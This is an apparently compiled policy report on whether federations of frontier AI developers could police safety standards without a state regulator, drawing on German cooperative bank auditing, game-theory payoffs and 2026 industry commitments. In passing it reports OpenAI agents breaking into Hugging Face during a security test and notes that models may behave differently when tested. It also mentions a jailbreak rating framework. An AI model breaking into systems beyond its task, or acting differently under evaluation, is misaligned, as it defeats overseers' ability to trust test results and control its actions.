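# Can peer federations of AI developers enforce safety standards without a central regulator? Evidence from cooperative banking

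## Cooperative banks, AI developers and enforcement among peers

A credit cooperative, or cooperative bank, belongs to its members, who are usually also its borrowers and depositors. Germany had thousands of them by the end of the nineteenth century, most of them tiny. They supervised one another largely through their own organizations, which sent auditors and could refuse credit to a badly run cooperative. The economic historian Guinnane (1995), in *Diversification, Liquidity, and Supervision for Small Financial Institutions*, judged this system "an effective alternative to government regulation".

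The companies that build the most capable AI systems now face a similar question. In late 2026 some of them are planning their own standards body, and it is far from clear that competitors can hold one another to safety rules without a government agency overseeing them. A federation is a body that member firms form and govern, and that sets rules for them and can inspect or penalise them. The German banks had several federations with decades of experience.

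### The German credit cooperatives

Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch, a liberal lawyer and politician, founded the first groups in the 1840s and 1850s, mostly in towns. Friedrich Raiffeisen took the idea to the countryside, and from the 1870s Wilhelm Haas built a looser rural network that outgrew both. All three thought ordinary banks could not serve artisans and small farmers because bankers, unlike neighbours, had no cheap way to learn who was reliable or to make a defaulter pay. In 1912, 71 percent of Raiffeisen's cooperatives were in places with 2,000 people or fewer.

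By the First World War, Germany had about 19,000 credit cooperatives, which accounted for about 8 percent of the country's banking liabilities. In the 1913 figures that Guinnane reproduces, which exclude private bankers, liabilities averaged roughly 280,000 marks per cooperative, compared with about 50 million marks for each of the 320 large commercial banks.

Being small enough for everyone to know everyone gave a cooperative local knowledge but limited its choice of managers. A management committee admitted members and granted loans, a supervisory committee was responsible for checking its decisions, and a part-time treasurer kept the books. In the villages the treasurer was often a schoolteacher and often the only paid employee. Cooperative manuals explained double-entry bookkeeping from the beginning because their readers had probably never heard of it.

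Depositors had reason to hesitate. The amateurs who ran cooperatives could make honest mistakes, and they were slow to notice a colleague's theft in a cash business. Rural cooperatives also lent for ten years or more while savers could withdraw at three months' notice, and one bad season could hurt borrowers and depositors in the same village together. Many cooperatives had unlimited liability, which discouraged people from joining because they feared a failure, which could in theory take everything a family owned. Guinnane (2003) points out in *A "Friend and Advisor"* that in practice few cooperatives failed, and members of those that did paid little.

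The cooperative movement created much of that fear itself. Schulze-Delitzsch's followers told the public that Raiffeisen's banks were unsound, Raiffeisen's followers replied in kind, and the public came to treat each group as a brand. In 1901 the Raiffeisen newspaper had to explain that a cooperative that had just collapsed was Genfingen in Rheinhessen, which was outside its group, and not the similarly named Raiffeisen cooperative Genfungen in Hesse-Kassel. Bad news from one village could frighten savers in a hundred others, yet village committees had little reason to consider that risk when they approved loans.

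To deal with this, the groups set up two regional bodies above the local banks. One was an auditing association that the cooperatives owned, which employed the auditors who inspected them. An auditor spent several days at a cooperative, went through its accounts and promissory notes, talked to the treasurer and both committees, and wrote a report to which the cooperative had to respond. The other was the central institution, a bank that the cooperatives also owned, which held their surplus funds and lent to them. The village bank at Leer kept 20 to 30 percent of its assets in its central institution in most years before 1913. Other cooperatives relied on theirs for loans when local deposits ran short.

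The auditing association and the central institution were separate organisations, and the link between them created the discipline. An auditing association alone could do little to a stubborn member except expel it. But a cooperative usually had to belong to the association before it could use the central institution, which ordinarily asked for the auditors' opinion before lending, so a village could lose its credit after a bad audit.

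Cooperative leaders worried that both bodies would create a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the loss. Schulze-Delitzsch opposed compulsory audits all his life, partly because he expected members and supervisory committees to rely on the auditor instead of staying vigilant themselves. Emergency loans from the central institutions to failing cooperatives protected the brand, but rescuing them too readily would encourage carelessness, and the soundest cooperatives might stay out rather than pay for the rescues.

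Local committees also resented the auditors, whom they found petty and expensive. Guinnane's 2003 article describes an underlying wish by each cooperative to escape the association's discipline while the others submitted to it.

### The same problem among AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from the problem that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

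The table shows the trap. Two firms each decide whether to test a new model fully or skip some tests and release it sooner. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B tests fully | Firm B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm A skips** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by testing. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by testing. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B, so both skip and get 1 each when they could have had 3 by testing. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma and illustrate the German committees' attitude.

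Now suppose a federation catches a firm that skips with probability *p* and makes it bear a penalty *F*, in the same units. Against a rival that tests, skipping brings 5 − *pF* on average and testing brings 3. Testing is at least as good once

*p* × *F* ≥ 2.

If the chance of detection, *p*, is 0.4, the penalty, *F*, must be at least 5, which equals the cheat's entire potential gain. Halving *p* doubles the minimum penalty to 10.

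An expected penalty too small to keep both firms testing can still keep one of them testing. If its rival skips, a firm compares 1 − *pF* from skipping with 0 from testing, so a *pF* of 1 is enough to keep it testing. At a *pF* of 1.5, the stable outcome is that one firm skips while the other does best to go on testing and take the loss. If the federation also mistakenly punishes a firm that did test, with probability *q*, the condition for both to test becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* ≥ 2, and with *q* = 0.1 the penalty has to rise from 5 to about 6.7.

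The prisoner's dilemma may not be the right model. Changing the 5 to a 2 turns the game into a stag hunt, in which each firm does best to test if the other tests and to skip testing if the other skips. Each firm then needs assurance that the other will test. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, a federation might achieve a good deal just by letting developers verify one another's testing, even before it fined anybody.

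In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether two firms race or show restraint depends on how dangerous the technology is to the firms themselves. Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from zero to full, while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If this risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. In a middle range, both racing and restraint are possible, and at high risk the only equilibrium is restraint.

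The model also gives a condition under which two tied firms that start level with safety do better by keeping pace with it than by racing forever. The effective hazard of disaster must be at least (1 − *g*) times the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they advance together at full speed. If that rate is 30 percent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the hazard must reach 0.15 a year, or roughly a one-in-seven chance of ruin each year. The threshold is this high because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. A federation of such firms could therefore agree unanimously to keep racing at a level of risk that most of the public would find unacceptable, and even good enforcement would not change that.

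Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a laboratory race (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) in which paired participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Raising the ceiling from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people chose unsafe development. Across 338 participants, people were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead.

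The researchers had not planned those last two analyses in advance. Also, the setback hit only the player who had risked it, whereas an AI disaster would harm others too. Still, if firms behave at all like these players, a lapse that rivals can see will lead to more lapses, and a member that is losing will be the most likely to break a safety rule.

### Four tasks of enforcement

Any system of enforcement, private or public, has four tasks: observing what members do, judging whether they have broken a rule, penalising them if they have, and stopping them from escaping the penalty by leaving. Observation and judgement determine *p* and the rate of false accusations, and the size of the penalty is *F*. A firm that would lose *L* by leaving will leave rather than accept a penalty above *L*, so the effective deterrent is the smaller of *F* and *L*. In the example with *p* = 0.4, a penalty of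 50 in a federation's statutes would deter nobody if a member would lose only 2 by leaving.

The German banks' auditors observed and judged the cooperatives, and the threat to a cooperative's credit made up most of the penalty. It was harder to stop cooperatives from escaping oversight. An 1889 law required cooperatives, but not joint-stock companies, to undergo audits, and that year 80 credit cooperatives turned themselves into joint-stock companies. Hans Crüger, who later led Schulze-Delitzsch's federation, attributed the conversions to fear of what auditors would find. Members stayed where the central institution was useful enough. Guinnane estimates from the membership list of the one in Cologne that only about 5 percent had left ten years after joining, and about half of those had dissolved.

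### Three meanings of "without a central regulator"

The phrase "without a central regulator" can describe an industry in which the state has no role. Firms choose whether to join a federation, and its power over them rests on contract, reputation and the services they would lose by leaving. Some German associations worked this way in the 1870s, when they made regular audits a condition of membership and the audits had no legal standing.

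It can also describe compelled membership, where the state orders every firm to belong to a federation but leaves inspection and punishment to the members. This prevents firms from leaving, but it doesn't help with the other three tasks and may weaken one of them, since a federation that must accept every firm cannot expel any. Crüger made much the same complaint in 1913, when he argued that compulsory membership would force the auditing associations to accept cooperatives they would rather have turned away. The 1889 law did not go this far. It required cooperatives to undergo an audit every other year, but a cooperative could stay out of the associations by asking the local court to appoint an auditor.

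On the loosest reading of "without a central regulator", peers enforce the standards and a state supervisor steps in if they are too lenient with one another. The federation's own staff examine the firms, and the supervisor checks that the federation is doing its job. One could fairly object that an industry with such a supervisor still has a central regulator. Peer enforcement might well work under this arrangement but fail in an industry with no state oversight, so a plain yes or no to the report's question would mislead.

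### Where the comparison strains

Bank losses are financial, and someone can usually repay them. In 1899 an auditor found that the late treasurer of the cooperative at Maulburg had taken about 1,275 marks for himself. Within days his widow and children had signed an agreement to repay it. A federation can survive failures like that one and learn from them. But the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model happens only once and leaves no members to discipline.

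Cooperative banks were also numerous, and a movement with thousands of members could expel one and carry on. Because each village bank mostly kept to its own district, it had little to gain from a neighbour's failure. Frontier developers, by contrast, are a handful of companies competing for the same customers. Expelling one would put a large part of the industry outside the rules, and every accusation would come from a competitor.

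A competent auditor could read most of a village bank's condition from its ledgers. Fraud could still escape notice, and the Raiffeisen group conceded in its report for 1908 that a treasurer near Berlin had forged receipts so well that an outside auditor would have missed it. But ledger entries do not change when an auditor reads them, whereas an AI model may behave differently when it is tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) says that a model should not be able to tell a well-designed test from real use. Developers can also withhold information. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a longer delay allows a firm to build a bigger lead before its rival can respond.

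## What AI developers have agreed by December 2026

Frontier AI developers have so far agreed to nothing that lets them punish one another. They exchange some information through an industry association. Six companies have also made safety promises to the White House, with the first deadline on 31 December 2026. Three of the six want to set up a standards body but have not yet settled its powers.

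### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The FMF is a non-profit association funded by its members. The founders opened it to companies that build frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and will contribute to the joint work. In October 2023, the founders and philanthropic donors started an AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million for outside research.

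The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to the end of July 2026, on subjects such as security for AI agents and third-party assessments. Judging by the titles, none assesses a named member. The German auditing associations, by contrast, existed largely to write assessments of the cooperatives that owned them.

Guidance can still help with enforcement if it gives rivals a common measure. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to release capabilities or information that its safeguards should block, and companies may rate the same jailbreak differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a shared method for scoring how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how broad that capability is, and how easy the jailbreak is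 to use and to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. If they don't, a federation that punished members based on these ratings would sometimes punish a careful one, and false accusations weaken deterrence.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws in models, threats such as unauthorised access, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum published a progress update on this sharing in February 2026 and an issue brief in May that also covered incident reporting and response.

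This agreement is the closest thing the developers have to observing one another, but most of it concerns attackers and weaknesses that several companies may share. As announced, it does not cover whether a member has followed its own safety rules.

The Forum can decide whom to admit and can expect members to contribute. It cannot send inspectors into a member company, delay a release or impose a fine. A company that ignored all 18 briefs would not break any rule. A company that left would lose access to the shared threat reports and might be embarrassed. That is probably a small loss for a company of this size, so even if the Forum adopted penalties, a member could escape a large one by leaving.

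### Anthropic's changed commitment

Without common rules, the firmest promises were those each developer made on its own. Anthropic made one of the strongest in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing not to train or release models beyond set capability levels without matching safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026. It gave competition as the reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It still promises to publish regular risk reports and to delay a dangerous model in some circumstances, chiefly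 when it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic is describing the position of the firm in the prisoner's dilemma above that tests fully while its rival skips testing, and so gets 0. Little holds a company to a promise that it can rewrite by itself, whatever its reasons. But if Anthropic means what it wrote, it should accept a strict rule again once its rivals are bound by the same rule, and a federation is one way to bind them. A sceptic would answer that any member under pressure could give the same reason for leaving the federation.

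### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists xAI as the signatory instead of SpaceX.

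The accord followed an embarrassing summer for the industry. In July, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the break-in.

The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sorts the commitments into four layers:

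- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends
- internal monitoring, by staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems
- audits by independent outsiders
- review of the company's progress by an independent committee of its board

The White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen among developers. He also argued that the models were so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to get into them.

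The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, now follows up on the commitments. It has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026), but in October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

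The September text had no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

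The companies have set a December date for hiring an auditor but none for completing an audit. They will also hire auditors up to a month before the standards are ready. Each company writes its own minimum standards, so a company with low standards could easily pass an honest audit. Each company also chooses its own auditor, whereas a German cooperative got whichever auditor its association sent.

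The board committee also has a precedent in the German cooperatives. Each had a supervisory committee to check on its managers, but the movement still found that it needed outside auditors.

Press reports disagree about how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that the White House said companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. Faisal also notes that the controls are supposed to monitor models' behavior in "critical areas", which nobody has defined. Without a definition, an auditor would have trouble finding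 a company in breach.

Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separately. On 4 December the Forum announced a technical committee. These changes give the Forum a semi-official role, but its membership is a poor fit for it. Only four of the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had founded the Forum or been announced as members by the summer of 2026. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord.

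Separately from the accord, the administration agreed with developers in August on a voluntary framework under which it can review frontier models. It decided not to publish the framework, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported, so the public does not know which models it covers or where the thresholds lie. The framework makes it harder to describe the accord as pure self-regulation. The companies are legally free to leave the accord, but an administration that already sees their models might find ways to make leaving unpleasant. No company has tried to leave yet, and it's hard to know how seriously they take the risk of government pressure.

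The Dumfries House Principles, a British set of promises made public in early December 2026, are looser still. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the ten principles after King Charles III invited companies and others to a meeting in Scotland. Developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone.

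### The planned standards authority

The plan for a standards body began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, which works under a federal agency. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been talking before Dario Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September.

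Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A Chinese-language account of the same reporting, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies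 to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Meta and Nvidia both signed the accord a few days after these reports appeared, which suggests that Zuckerberg and Huang were willing to accept safety promises that carried no penalty.

SAFA's main functions would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors.

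Certification matters most for the accord, because an auditor who could lose a licence for a lenient report has a reason to resist pressure from the client paying for it. But the six companies must hire their auditors by 31 December, probably before SAFA exists to certify anyone.

The working group has left much else undecided, including whether SAFA should test models itself or leave testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that already does some of it. Some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up.

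The rules for membership are also unsettled. The planners do not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-source developers, though the standards could cover their models later if they became capable enough. SAFA would set these capability thresholds. Unless outsiders have a real say, three of the frontier companies would decide when a rival must be assessed.

The body's independence may depend partly on who runs it. People discussed for the top posts have included Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. The planners had not yet approached some of the people on their list. Even a respected chair would be of limited use without powers.

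According to Stan's article on the plan, nobody has set out how SAFA would enforce its standards. It is not known whether SAFA could fine a member, publish an adverse finding or delay a release, or what a company would lose by staying out.

Little information about SAFA has emerged since September. In October, Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If SAFA became that organisation, it would have a degree of official approval, but permission alone would not subject it to supervision or oblige anyone to join.

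### The argument over self-policing

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. In an open letter to Congress in early December, he asked for immediate legislation and a standalone AI regulator to enforce rules on the major developers. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea of AI developers policing themselves.

Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing each other, while the American public bears the consequences. He wanted legal liability and regulation to change that. Fudenberg and Koh's model is consistent with his argument, since its firms count only their own losses.

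Some objections come from within the industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum complained that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution, whether or not it solves the problem. This complaint is reasonable, since SAFA would share part of its remit with the Forum.

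The companies' case rests largely on expertise and money. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract the best technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. The doubts about CAISI's resources support his argument. But companies can fund a regulator without governing it, so the argument supports only industry funding.

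They can also point to the lack of an alternative. Trump opposes federal legislation, and Congress had reached an impasse by the time of the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it would not be the last thing the companies did. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also considered the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

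The two sides disagree less than the rhetoric suggests, at least in the case of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked for federal oversight before settling for a body of their own. Self-policing is worth having if the realistic alternative is no oversight, but much less so if it gives Congress a reason to wait.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that propose a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system for evaluating advanced models, and government power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the bills has passed. If one did, SAFA might end up under a federal agency, as FINRA is.

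### Scores on the four tasks

The table rates each arrangement on the four tasks of enforcement. "Partial" means that a mechanism exists, but either the company under scrutiny largely controls it or it covers only part of the task. A "full" rating would require a body that the company does not control. The better German auditing associations would earn a full rating for observing, because their own auditors inspected a cooperative's books on site. No arrangement among AI developers yet earns a full rating on any task. Damage to reputation may add some penalty under every arrangement, but the ratings exclude it because no one has measured how much.

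| Arrangement | Observing | Judging | Penalising | Stopping escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Partial: members share threats and flaws | Partial: a common scale for jailbreaks, no rulings on members | None | None |
| Anthropic's own policy | Partial: regular risk reports | Partial: mostly Anthropic's own judgement | None | None: Anthropic can rewrite it |
| White House accord | Partial: auditors due by 31 December, no date for finished audits | Partial: a committee of the company's own board | None announced | None: voluntary |
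| SAFA (planned) | Planned: incident reports and certified auditors | Planned: common standards | Undecided | Undecided |
| Dumfries House Principles | None | None | None | None |

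## Compulsory audits of cooperative banks

Some German associations required their members to undergo audits in the 1870s. Most of the cooperative groups required them by 1881, and Haas's group did by 1882, according to the histories cited in *A "Friend and Advisor"*. The state made audits compulsory by law in 1889, and in 1934 it required every cooperative to join an auditing association.

### The law of 1889

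Article 51 of the cooperatives act of May 1889 set the two-year rule and let each cooperative choose between an association's auditor and one appointed by the local court. The act did not require the court's appointee to know anything about cooperatives. Most auditors outside the associations were bank employees, notaries, mayors or company managers, as Guinnane (2001) notes in *El "amigo y consejero"*, an earlier Spanish version of the same article.

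This choice was a compromise. Proposals in the early 1880s would have made the auditors state officials. Schulze-Delitzsch admired the English practice of auditing companies, but he expected state auditors to be a first step towards government control of the movement. He died in 1883, but the act largely met his objection by letting the movement's own associations carry out the audits.

After an audit, the supervisory committee only had to present the auditor's report to the next general meeting and tell members what it had done about any defects. Nobody had to follow the auditor's advice. Joint-stock companies faced no comparable audit requirement until September 1931, so until then cooperatives could still avoid audits by becoming joint-stock companies, as 80 credit cooperatives had done in 1889.

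Some cooperatives were not covered by the act. One of them, at Ansbach in Bavaria, failed in 1901 with losses of about 1.25 million marks, including a loan of 350,000 marks to a Munich coffee house. It belonged to an association in Schulze-Delitzsch's group, but it had been set up under an older Bavarian law that required no audit. According to Guinnane, the newspapers of both the Schulze-Delitzsch and Haas groups emphasized this. Both groups had reputations to protect, and one failure can't show that an audit would have prevented it, but an auditor reviewing the loans could hardly have missed the one to the coffee house.

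Few cooperatives used the court's auditor. Official figures for 1914 imply that about 680 of roughly 19,100 credit cooperatives, or less than 4 percent, belonged to no association. The unaffiliated cooperatives with unlimited liability averaged 215 members, compared with 95 in Haas's group and 110 in Raiffeisen's. Some were old and large enough to have a reputation of their own. Others had been expelled from an association.

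Peter Beham, who wrote a 1940 study of compulsory auditing, claimed that these independent cooperatives went bankrupt more often. Guinnane knows of no evidence for the claim. Even if it were true, it would be weak evidence of the value of an association's audits, because the independents included cooperatives that the associations had already thrown out.

### Compulsory membership from 1934

The movement was arguing about compulsory membership before the First World War. In 1914 a writer named Petersen answered Crüger's objections in the Schulze-Delitzsch group's journal. He wanted every cooperative to join an association, but to be free to choose which one and to switch later. He observed that some cooperatives stayed out because they disliked the auditors' interference and the associations' higher fees.

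In 1934, under the National Socialists, Germany amended its cooperatives act to require cooperatives to join an auditing association. A presidential emergency decree of October 1932 had already dealt partly with cooperative auditing, according to *Genossenschaftswesen*, an index of parliamentary records from the Bayerische Staatsbibliothek. The rule's origins are still debated. Bode (2021), in *Die Anordnung der Pflichtmitgliedschaft von Genossenschaften in einem Prüfungsverband*, responds to Wilhelm Kaltenborn's book on the subject, whose title means "The Overpowering".

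The rule stayed in force after the regime ended, and in 2001 the Federal Constitutional Court held that compulsory membership was compatible with the constitutional freedom of association. As Kober (2014) explains in *Die Pflichtmitgliedschaft auf dem Prüfstand*, the court relied on a traditional view that a business association must either guarantee enough equity capital or accept other controls. A cooperative's capital can shrink because members who leave may withdraw their shares, and on this view the audit partly makes up for that weakness.

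Heß (2009) wrote in *Die Pflichtmitgliedschaft in den Prüfungsverbänden auf dem Prüfstand* that developments in German and European cooperative law had created growing pressure to justify compulsory membership in auditing federations.

The current German statute, the *Gesetz betreffend die Erwerbs- und Wirtschaftsgenossenschaften* (Bundesministerium der Justiz), has separate provisions for the compulsory audit, compulsory membership and a change of association. If a cooperative leaves its association, the court sets a deadline for it to join another and dissolves it if it misses that deadline. These rules are close to what Petersen proposed.

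The 1934 change also made expulsion a heavier penalty. Before then, an expelled cooperative lost its auditors and usually its access to the central institution, but it could keep trading with a court-appointed auditor. Under the present law, it cannot keep trading unless another association accepts it.

### An audit at Miel in 1909

Most audits took place on site, but some associations audited by post. The treasurer sent in the books, and the association checked and returned them. This was cheaper than a visit, but critics thought it less reliable because the auditor never met anyone.

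Guinnane followed one of these through the surviving papers of the cooperative at Miel, a village near Rheinbach in the Prussian Rhineland. The cooperative was young, and in 1906 it had 24 members and had made only one sizeable loan. But it held some large deposits, including one of 30,000 marks, and had placed most of the money with its central institution.

The auditor was named Schwamborn. Auditors like him went through the accounts and loan papers, compared the membership list with the court's copy, and looked for large loans that the supervisory committee had not approved. In 1897 the Prussian interior ministry had told auditors to find out how and how often the supervisory committee checked the managers.

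Schwamborn found the books in order but was unhappy with almost everything else. The management committee had met only once in 1908, and the members had never held a general meeting. The head of the supervisory committee had been dead for more than a year, and nobody had replaced him. In his report of 17 March 1909, Schwamborn wrote that the cooperative was meeting none of its obligations.

His report went to both the cooperative and the auditing association in Cologne. On 18 May the association wrote to Miel, called the committees' neglect regrettable and gave them four weeks to report what they had done about it. A second audit, on 15 June, was satisfactory.

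The auditor found no sign of theft at Miel, but he did find that nobody supervised the treasurer, who was in charge of large deposits. The cooperative would have passed an audit that covered only its ledgers.

Miel had more money than it could lend, so the usual threat to a cooperative's credit was probably weak. Expulsion would have been more serious, because an expelled cooperative usually lost its place at the central institution and had to deposit its money elsewhere. The risk of expulsion may explain why one stern letter was enough.

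Letters did not always work. At Limbach, in what is now the Saarland, auditors complained repeatedly between 1901 and 1915 that the cooperative had ignored the previous year's recommendations. The members did little to enforce them, and only 14 of 83 came to the general meeting in 1904.

Limbach struggled to attract deposits in its early years, so the threat to its credit should have been stronger than at Miel. The defects may have been minor, but the complaints recurred for 14 years, which suggests that an association would tolerate a lot before using its heavier penalties.

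### What the audits caught

The Raiffeisen group tried to audit every cooperative once a year, twice as often as the law required. It audited about 75 percent of them in 1913, a good year. The average audit in 1906 took 3.7 days, but audits averaged 1.7 days in the Nuremberg region and 5.4 in Strasbourg. Auditors spent longer on cooperatives that also traded in farm supplies, and in some regions they lost days to travel or to helping villagers start new cooperatives. Audits went faster at cooperatives that were audited regularly, because their books were in better shape.

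In 1907, the Berlin association of the Raiffeisen group graded its members and rated 57 percent of treasurers "good" or "very good", compared with about 40 percent of management committees and 35 percent of supervisory committees. The supervisory committee, which was meant to watch the managers from inside, was usually the weakest part of the cooperative. Elsewhere, auditors had to remind supervisory committees to meet.

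The Raiffeisen group's auditors found seven cases of embezzlement in 3,301 cooperatives in 1906, and four in 3,339 in 1907. The group published these numbers partly to justify its fees, and said prompt discovery had kept the losses small. The numbers exclude any theft the auditors missed.

Auditors missed some frauds. The treasurer near Berlin who forged receipts had been withdrawing money from the cooperative's account at the central institution. His supervisory committee caught him, probably because it knew he had been told to make the withdrawals. Auditors understood accounts better than the villagers did, but visited for only a few days a year.

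In 1912 Germany's highest court confirmed that an association was not liable for losses that its audit had failed to prevent, so the associations had to find other ways to keep their auditors careful. From 1906 the Raiffeisen group employed "super-auditors", who repeated selected audits to check the first auditor's work. Guinnane found no case in which an auditor had helped a treasurer hide a theft, although a successful conspiracy would leave little trace.

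### The auditor as friend and advisor

In his 1913 handbook, Anton Quabeck, an influential figure in the Westphalian association, described the auditor as a "friend and advisor". The phrase also appears in other cooperative publications of the time. Quabeck argued that part-time amateurs needed someone independent to consult.

The phrase also had a diplomatic use. An auditor was usually an outsider, and often much younger than the respected villagers whose work he had come to criticise. People are more likely to show a visitor their muddled accounts if they expect help rather than punishment, so the phrase would have improved the auditors' chances of finding a problem early, though nobody measured by how much.

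Much of the associations' work was teaching. In 1914 the Raiffeisen group ran bookkeeping courses of four to six days for treasurers and one-day courses for committee members, and more than 300 people attended. The associations also sold printed forms and published handbooks with tables for calculating interest. The formal course that the group set up for its auditors in 1913 spent only 42 of its 516 hours specifically on auditing, compared with 96 on cooperative law and 90 on bookkeeping.

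An auditor's advice was also useful after a theft. At Maulburg, the auditor who discovered the late treasurer's embezzlement spoke at a general meeting the same day. He told the members not to blame the committees or the new treasurer, because no member had objected to the false accounts a year earlier. Guinnane suggests that hearing this from an outsider may have kept infighting from destroying the cooperative.

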